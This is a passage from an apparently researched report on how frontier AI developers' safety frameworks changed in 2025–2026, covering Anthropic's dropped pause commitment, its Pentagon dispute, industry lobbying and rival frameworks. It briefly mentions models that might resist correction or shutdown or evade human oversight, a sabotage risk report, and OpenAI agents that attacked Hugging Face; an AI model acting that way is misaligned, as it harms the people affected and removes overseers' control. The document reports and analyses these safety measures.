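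He also opposed any promise to pause regardless of what others did. He argued that in the conditions of early 2026, a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire staff. He accepted that a pause might be wise in future, depending partly on the political situation. He treated politics as a lasting condition and did not describe the events of 2025 as the trigger.

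Another Anthropic researcher, who had defended the original policy, gave politics more weight. He argued that the plan always depended heavily on turning such policies into regulation, and that Anthropic moved to a plan based on transparency because regulation had become extremely unlikely. The two accounts are compatible if the prospects for regulation were already poor before Trump took office and then got worse. Together they suggest that the political turn removed what hope of regulation remained, but that the difficulties Karnofsky described would have required some revision anyway.

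Anthropic also argued in version 3.0 that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the argument in an essay published in November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a company could raise standards across the industry more effectively if it was ahead, but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the race.

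### Objections and replies

Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the policy was firm, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

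Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the old policy already contained an escape clause, the 2024 footnote about careless rivals. This is a good answer to the claim that the written policy was unconditional, but a weaker one to people who relied on employees' spoken assurances, which the footnote did not cancel. The clause also covered only certain behaviour by rivals, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

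Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause, but decided against it. He expected that invoking the clause would cause no useful alarm and would teach other developers that they could discard a promise once it became inconvenient. He also thought that staff could not sensibly work towards both the Roadmap's achievable goals and the old policy's much higher ones. This is a reasonable argument about management, but waiting would have left the public with a stricter standard for judging the company.

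Mowshowitz raised a different problem. Anthropic says its recommendations are what the industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks low, so if Anthropic does less than it recommends, then by its own account its safeguards are not enough. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and cited another commentator, Peter Wildeford, who judged that falling short in this way would show that voluntary self-governance had largely failed. Anthropic would partly agree, because it argues that no single company can keep the overall risk low. The disagreement is over whether a company in the lead should still hold itself to the higher standard.

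Williams and Freund respond to claims that Anthropic had abandoned safety by stressing that it did not lower any safeguard already in operation. This is true of version 3.0, which keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. But critics were mainly worried about safeguards that Anthropic had promised for more capable models and had not yet built. Outsiders would see the practical difference only when a model needed the missing protection.

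Williams and Freund also asked why a company that blames weak regulation does not campaign harder for strong regulation, though they recognised that the political environment made this difficult. Anthropic did make an ambitious proposal in version 3.0, writing that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also promised a "regulatory ladder" of policies that would become stricter as risks grew.

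According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin later criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. He also objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including support for California's transparency law and a delay to the Mythos model. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's November essay called for federal legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of models with unacceptable risks.

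That proposal addresses much of the criticism about ambition, but it came nine months after Anthropic cited the political climate as a reason to promise less. The company would have had a stronger case in February if it had published the bill it wanted when it gave up the policy.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They compared three options for Anthropic and preferred that it drop the promise and explain why. Keeping the promise and pausing would mean falling behind, and keeping it but using the escape clause would reward Anthropic for claiming that its models added little to the danger.

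They also thought Risk Reports and the Roadmap made up for some of the loss, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and outsiders would learn more about models that companies use only internally. But Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to redact. Williams and Freund suggested commitments it could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

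They were still mainly concerned that dropping the pause commitment would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also pointed out that a pause would have sent a credible signal, because politicians and competitors would notice if Anthropic stopped work over a model it considered too dangerous. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would probably attract much less attention. That could make regulation even less likely, worsening the political problem that Anthropic had given as a reason for the change.

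Williams and Freund worried that other developers would treat the rewrite as an excuse. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating on pauses. Those retreats fit the worry, but the companies may have had their own reasons, and the reviewers' finding does not show that they were following Anthropic.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

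By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the new policy four times. In version 3.1, effective 2 April, it stated that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. In version 3.2, effective 29 April, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and required that the trust approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, effective 26 May, it narrowed its threshold for new weapons to models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

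Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now has to disclose where it has redacted the public version of a report. But it has to show the full text to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

It had the most trouble defining the threshold for AI research, which it rewrote four times in 21 months.

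| Version | When a model crosses the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | It could replace an entry-level remote researcher, or make one year bring what had on average taken two |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic turns these into two separate thresholds |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, but Anthropic makes clear that it means progress in AI abilities and not researchers' productivity |
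| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research |

To illustrate a doubling, Anthropic starts with a year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, one year would bring two such years of progress, an 81-fold gain. The second test in version 3.4 counts only acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. In a hypothetical case, models used to improve by 10 points a year, a chip shortage would now cut this to 5, and AI tools bring it back to 10. AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed on this test.

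Anthropic reasoned that in such a case the trend would probably continue and not accelerate. That reasoning is defensible if the aim is to detect the start of runaway progress. But the same threshold also determines when external review can become mandatory and when Anthropic's promises to delay a model can apply, so a narrower definition postpones those duties. None of the four revisions cites politics, and together they do not clearly loosen or tighten the policy.

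The first tests of the new system are encouraging but limited. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models claim by claim and includes a section on the weaknesses of its analysis. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR doubted the method behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished its automated system for attacking its own filters on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic did its own evaluation, comparing the system with what its outside testers had found between April and September.

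On 19 October the company added a plan to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics were then accusing the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. That would fit the policy's AI research threshold, but Techkoll's article is a short AI-written summary and is weak evidence that Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed.

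### A delay that the policy did not require

Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no safety incident prompted the delay. Mathur reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

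These decisions support Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without having promised to. Leading American developers were often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay was a real concession. But it was far shorter than the years-long delay he thought the old policy might require, and Anthropic chose its length and could end it.

Amodei had not returned to the old position. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The administration uses a similar argument about China to resist regulation, whereas Amodei used his to argue for a slower pace set by law.

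## Pressure and lobbying between the administration and the companies

Anthropic described the political climate as something it had to work within, but the frontier developers had also tried to shape it. In March 2025 they told the White House what they wanted in the AI Action Plan, and some asked for relief from state laws. The administration also pressed the companies, most forcefully in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. That demand concerned one customer's use of Claude and had little to do with the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework.

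### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the Action Plan. He told agencies to buy only language models that followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" meant a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" meant developers should not build partisan judgements into its answers. A supplier that broke these terms could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

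A developer could meet both principles without changing its safety framework, since neither dealt with weapons, hacking or loss of control. But the order gave developers that sold to the government a reason to show that their models were politically neutral. That October, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that had found Claude less politically biased than most rival models. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* covered his assurances. Amodei also wrote that no company's model is fully balanced in every reply.

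### Sacks's accusation

Amodei was responding to accusations that went beyond bias. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means a company bending regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

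Trump's AI advisor, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in response to an essay by the company's Jack Clark. Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. He called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

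A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listed areas where the company agreed with the administration. Anthropic had praised the Action Plan, supported Trump's efforts to expand energy supply and offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. But Amodei stood by the positions that had angered Sacks, which were Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and its support for SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. He said he preferred a national standard but could not wait for Congress. He also argued that selling American chips to China endangered the country's lead far more than a single state law did.

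Sacks's complaint about startups is weak against SB 53, because the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. His claim about Anthropic's motives is harder to settle. A law that makes every large developer publish a framework adds little work for a company that already has one, so Anthropic could have both believed in the law and benefited from it.

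Sacks attacked Anthropic's public statements and lobbying, but did not ask it to change its safety framework, the RSP. A company that wanted to avoid such attacks would therefore have had reason to talk less about regulation, but no particular reason to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic changed its tone somewhat. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met administration officials and senators in December to repair relations, and stressed the importance of "winning the AI race". But Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported.

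### The Pentagon's demand

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement. By February 2026 it was pressing four leading developers to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

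Anthropic would not agree without two exceptions, which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained:

- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** He supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
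- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These select and attack targets without a human. He thought they might one day prove vital to defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had offered to work on their reliability with the department, which had not accepted.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to back down. Fortune (2026) reported two threats beyond ending the contract. One was to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it. That designation is normally used for foreign firms such as Huawei. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act. Prominent Republicans had objected when Biden used the same law merely to collect reports from AI developers.

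Amodei refused two days later. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth sets his deadline. Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its RSP the same day |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses to drop the two exceptions |
| 27 February | Trump says the government will stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation, and the Pentagon announces a deal with OpenAI |
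| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
| March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | The California judge permanently blocks the designation before her |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
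| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse |

Trump and Hegseth made their announcements on social media, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The formal letter was narrower than the threats. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department, so most of Anthropic's customers were unaffected. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

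Spread over two years, the $200 million contract was worth $100 million a year, or about 1.4% of the $7 billion in annualised revenue that Amodei had reported for Anthropic in October 2025. The designation could cost the company much more, because it also affected other companies that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

### Why two courts disagreed

The California case concerned a procurement law on the risk of an "adversary" compromising a military system. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that the Pentagon really feared sabotage. The *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) notes that officials kept pursuing a contract immediately after acting against the company, telling it "we are very close here", and were still discussing how to use its Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. In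 March she had written that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her August ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

The Washington case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". The majority decided that a supplier need not be hostile to count as a risk. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence included Claude's refusals of questions from researchers at one agency, and a statement by Anthropic that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during fighting, and the majority considered that fear reasonable.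 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

The surviving designation is still in force. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they must remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's argument that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

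### Usage rules and safety frameworks

Press reports often said the Pentagon was attacking Anthropic's "safety guardrails", a phrase that makes it easy to confuse the company's usage rules with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Usage rules limit what customers may do with a model, while the RSP ties protections to what the model can do. Neither disputed exception was a capability threshold, so Anthropic could have abandoned either the exceptions or the RSP while keeping the other unchanged.

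The appeals court majority made a similar distinction, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the designation was unconnected to the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Lin, considering the same events under the other law, found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. If she was right, the pressure was aimed partly at Anthropic's willingness to criticise the government, and other developers might have become more cautious about speaking out. Neither finding suggests that officials wanted weaker thresholds for biological weapons or AI research.

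Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests as one of the safeguards their safety frameworks require. The appeals court treated Anthropic's training of Claude as a possible constraint on military operations and counted past refusals as evidence of risk, even though Anthropic had later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. A developer with large defence contracts therefore has a new reason to make its military models refuse less often. It could do so without changing its public models, as Anthropic already did by offering special versions to the government.

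The Pentagon's objection has also been unclear. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Amodei had described, but Michael may have been talking about the company's standard terms rather than the contract it had offered the Pentagon.

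OpenAI said in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts barred mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very close to Anthropic's. The contracts may differ in who decides whether a particular use breaks them, which could explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms but punished Anthropic for its own. Usage limits remained in the industry despite the pressure on Anthropic.

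### Whether the ultimatum changed Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its weaker RSP on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but the company told the Wall Street Journal that the two were unrelated, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols*. A source told CNN the same. Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* also cites an interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

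The Pentagon's ultimatum almost certainly did not cause Anthropic's policy rewrite. A company has an obvious interest in denying that it gave way to a threat, so Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its statements. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand two days later, knowing that it could lose the contract and be blacklisted, and Hegseth went ahead with the designation a week after that. The rewrite gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for, and Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the new policy a year earlier. Months of negotiation with the Pentagon may still have strengthened Anthropic's view that Washington was hostile to safety rules.

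### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Developers began trying to influence the administration well before it put this kind of pressure on them. The White House science office invited proposals for the Action Plan, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic responded in March 2025. They agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China, but asked the government for different things.

**China.** OpenAI warned that burdensome state laws would help Chinese developers, which did not have to follow them. Meta presented open models as the way for American technology to prevail. Google wanted export controls that would not disadvantage American cloud companies, while Anthropic wanted stricter controls on chips.

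OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. This went much further than asking for relief from Biden's reporting rule, because it would have overridden laws that the federal government had not written. Anthropic later opposed the moratorium on state laws because it offered no federal standard in their place.

Google argued that developers should not automatically be liable when customers misuse a model, because developers often cannot see or control how it is used. OpenAI wanted liability protection for companies that cooperated with the federal government.

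OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation, including testing, in exchange for relief from state laws. Anthropic wanted the government to develop its own ability to test models for national security threats.

The White House adopted much of what the four companies proposed. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and praised the faster permits for data centres and the support for safety testing. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. The four companies' proposals concerned rules that others might impose on them, not their own safety frameworks.

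### SB 53 and political money

Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI bill. In August 2025 OpenAI asked the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, so it would have qualified without doing anything new.

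Some of the same disagreements reached election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Meta set up its own political groups the next month, with a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. On the other side, Duffy and Eadicicco report that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

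Anthropic made that donation shortly before it cited the political climate as a reason to weaken its RSP, so it was already spending money to change that climate. This partly answers Williams and Freund's criticism that it should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic was also outspent, since Leading the Future alone had commitments at least five times as large.

These sums are too small to show what companies thought about their own safeguards, and a donor can want several things from a politician. But they are evidence that developers and investors believed binding rules were still possible, since people rarely spend $100 million to stop laws they think have no chance of passing.

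### If the companies asked for the turn

It is hard to tell how much the political turn changed companies' safety policies, because companies that lobbied for lighter rules helped bring the turn about. If it had been an outside shock, meaning an event the companies did not help cause, one could compare their policies before and after it and attribute at least some of the difference to politics.

Competition can lead to softer policy in both Washington and a company, even when politicians did not influence the company. Suppose a developer is losing customers to a faster rival and decides that caution is too great a disadvantage. It asks Washington to override state laws and removes a promise from its own safety framework. Washington then takes up the cause. Because both policies soften at about the same time, an outsider might conclude that politicians had influenced the developer.

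This problem affects some parts of the turn more than others. Trump revoked Biden's AI order nearly two months before the companies sent in their proposals, so the proposals cannot have caused that decision. The January orders did not mention preempting state laws, however. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption in March, and Republicans in Congress proposed the moratorium that spring. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but investors and conservative groups also wanted preemption, and Congress rejected it twice that year.

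The opposite reading is that the companies adapted their public language to a government they could not influence. The administration had already made AI dominance its policy when they wrote to it, and any sensible applicant would have explained its requests in those terms. Meta had described its first safety framework in similar language in February. Anthropic is the best example. Amodei praised the administration wherever he could, which did little to protect the company, yet he continued to support SB 53 and refused the Pentagon's demand.

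That reading works less well for OpenAI and Google. They cited competition with China to ask for specific legal changes, which would have reduced their obligations under any president. OpenAI offered something in exchange. Both companies may have exaggerated how much they cared about China, but they had a clear commercial interest in the preemption they requested.

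## Frameworks that held or became stricter after the political turn

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each applied stronger safeguards or wrote a stricter rule within about six months of sending the White House their proposals for the Action Plan. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, OpenAI treated a product as High risk for biology in July, and Google DeepMind added a capability threshold in September. These steps are evidence against a general retreat, but they are weaker evidence that the companies had become more cautious, since Anthropic and OpenAI were applying rules they had already written.

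### Anthropic turns on ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first model under that standard, and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic explained in its announcement that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but that ASL-3 was required because it could not yet show the model was far enough below that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff had begun preparing the safeguards when the company's newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them.

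Anthropic runs the real-time classifiers it had planned in 2024, then uses more powerful ones afterwards to look for people who got past the first set. It lets some users work without this filtering. To protect the model weights, it limited how much data could leave its systems, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The weights are a very large file, so this limit makes stealing them slower and the thief easier to catch.

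Anthropic's practice became stricter while its written policy became slightly looser. Eight days before announcing its ASL-3 decision on 22 May, it narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop. As news of the decision broke, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The title describes the policy edits better than the safeguards, which were stronger than any Anthropic had applied to an earlier model.

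### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology, without proof that it had crossed that threshold. Under the framework OpenAI had adopted in April, a High model needs safeguards before release.

OpenAI took the same approach to hacking a year later. In August 2026 it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find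 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

In the framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. Pausing only the work that fell short of the new controls is a narrower step. But OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical, so the promise did not strictly apply.

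Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that teams could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

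OpenAI's practice therefore became stricter while the text of its framework stayed the same. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching thresholds largely set in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company presented this as a wider tightening, not only a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, models that only its own staff use, and public releases.

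### Google DeepMind's third framework

Google DeepMind made the clearest additions to its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. This version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm.

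This addition seems unlikely to have been an attempt to please Washington. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks five months earlier, and Trump had signed his order on "woke AI" in July. A company wary of appearing to police opinion could have left the subject alone. But the threshold concerns what an attacker could do with a model, so Google DeepMind could adopt it without restricting political speech.

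Version 3.0 also covered models that might resist being corrected or shut down. Google DeepMind already reviewed a "safety case", a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks to a manageable level, before releasing a model that had reached a relevant threshold. It extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such models could do damage before release.

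Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026. These levels trigger a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards when the possible harm is significant but not yet severe. The company also raised the security it recommends for models that cross its misuse thresholds. Older versions recommended RAND's Level 2, and the new standard adds background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and 24-hour incident response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, called the new version a meaningful improvement but criticised the company for involving outsiders only "as needed" and for not explaining who can block a release.

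The company's practice tightened too. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes that finding in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 217 pages in the safety report and complained that many of its scores were hard to interpret. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included new assessments of how far AI had automated Google DeepMind's own research and of the risk of losing control of a model. It found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI had taken over some parts.

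However, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The Index does not date the change, but Google DeepMind has published only three versions since the original, so it must have come between February 2025 and April 2026.

### Meta, xAI and the frameworks that stayed the same

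Meta had not changed its first framework by December 2025, when METR last compared the policies. By 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, Meta had added provisions on loss of control, which its first version left out. The institute's reviewers praised the analysis of how attacks might happen but thought the framework covered chemical and biological risks inadequately. They also found that Meta had weakened its position on pauses and gave its board no power over releases. The framework covers more risks than before but is less strict about what happens when a model is too dangerous. Meta also now pays outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

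The reviewers found some of the risk analysis in xAI's final framework useful, but they found no procedure for deciding on release once a threshold is crossed, and nobody with defined authority to decide. The framework is longer than what xAI had in February 2025 but contains little more that could bind the company.

Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA, which had not revised their 2025 frameworks by that December, had neither retreated nor tightened on paper.

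### Classifying the changes

The table below compares each change with the company's own previous text or practice.

- A change is stricter if the company added a danger, threshold, safeguard or duty and took nothing away.
- A change is looser if the company removed or narrowed one of these, or made it conditional, and added nothing.
- A change is mixed if the company did both, even if one part mattered far more.

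An item counts only if the company had attached some consequence to it. That condition decides the hardest case, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 3.0 had a separate category for misalignment, with critical levels for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with AI research and put the concern about human control in the lower, "tracked" tier, while raising its security standard. The change looks mixed because a danger that once had critical levels now has only a tracked one.

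But in the 2025 text, Google DeepMind described the misalignment levels as exploratory, "intended for illustration only", and did not link them to any rule on acceptable risk. The new level triggers an assessment and safeguards, so the table counts version 3.1 as stricter. The new level's weak point is its definition, which applies when a model's significant undermining of human control "cannot be ruled out". The GovAI analysis called this notably vague and found it unclear which tests would settle the question. If Google DeepMind never finds that a model meets the definition, the merger will have weakened the framework after all.

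The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barred the release of a model whose persuasion risk was graded too high. OpenAI removed that duty when it dropped the persuasion category in April 2025.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 adds security recommendations and makes some protocols depend on rivals | Text: mixed | Work with experts |
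| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others | First frameworks | Text: stricter | The Seoul pledge (Meta) |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.1 adds a threshold for state weapons programmes and drops a promise to write tests in advance | Text: mixed | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | New framework tracks self-improving AI, drops persuasion and adds a competitor clause | Text: mixed | Stronger models, faster releases, more developers |
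| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.2 excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Text: looser | The main danger was misuse, not theft |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Turns on ASL-3 | Practice: stricter | It had not placed Claude Opus 4 far enough below the threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High for biology | Practice: stricter | Precaution |
| Later in 2025 | xAI | Final framework lists optional safeguards | Text: no clear change | Not recorded by reviewers |
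| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 adds manipulation and reviews of internal deployments | Text: stricter | Expert advice and lessons from earlier versions |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Voids its pause commitments | Text: looser | Not recorded by reviewers |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic | Publishes a promised report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Practice: stricter | The AI research threshold had become hard to rule out |
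| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment and adds Risk Reports | Text: mixed | Unclear thresholds, the political climate, safeguards beyond one company's reach |
| 24 March 2026 | Anthropic | Gives staff more ways to report breaches of its policy | Text: stricter | Consistency with version 3.0 |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 strengthen outside review and narrow two thresholds | Text: mixed | Clearer definitions, sensitive information |
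| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 adds tracked levels and raises security | Text: stricter | Spotting less extreme risks sooner |
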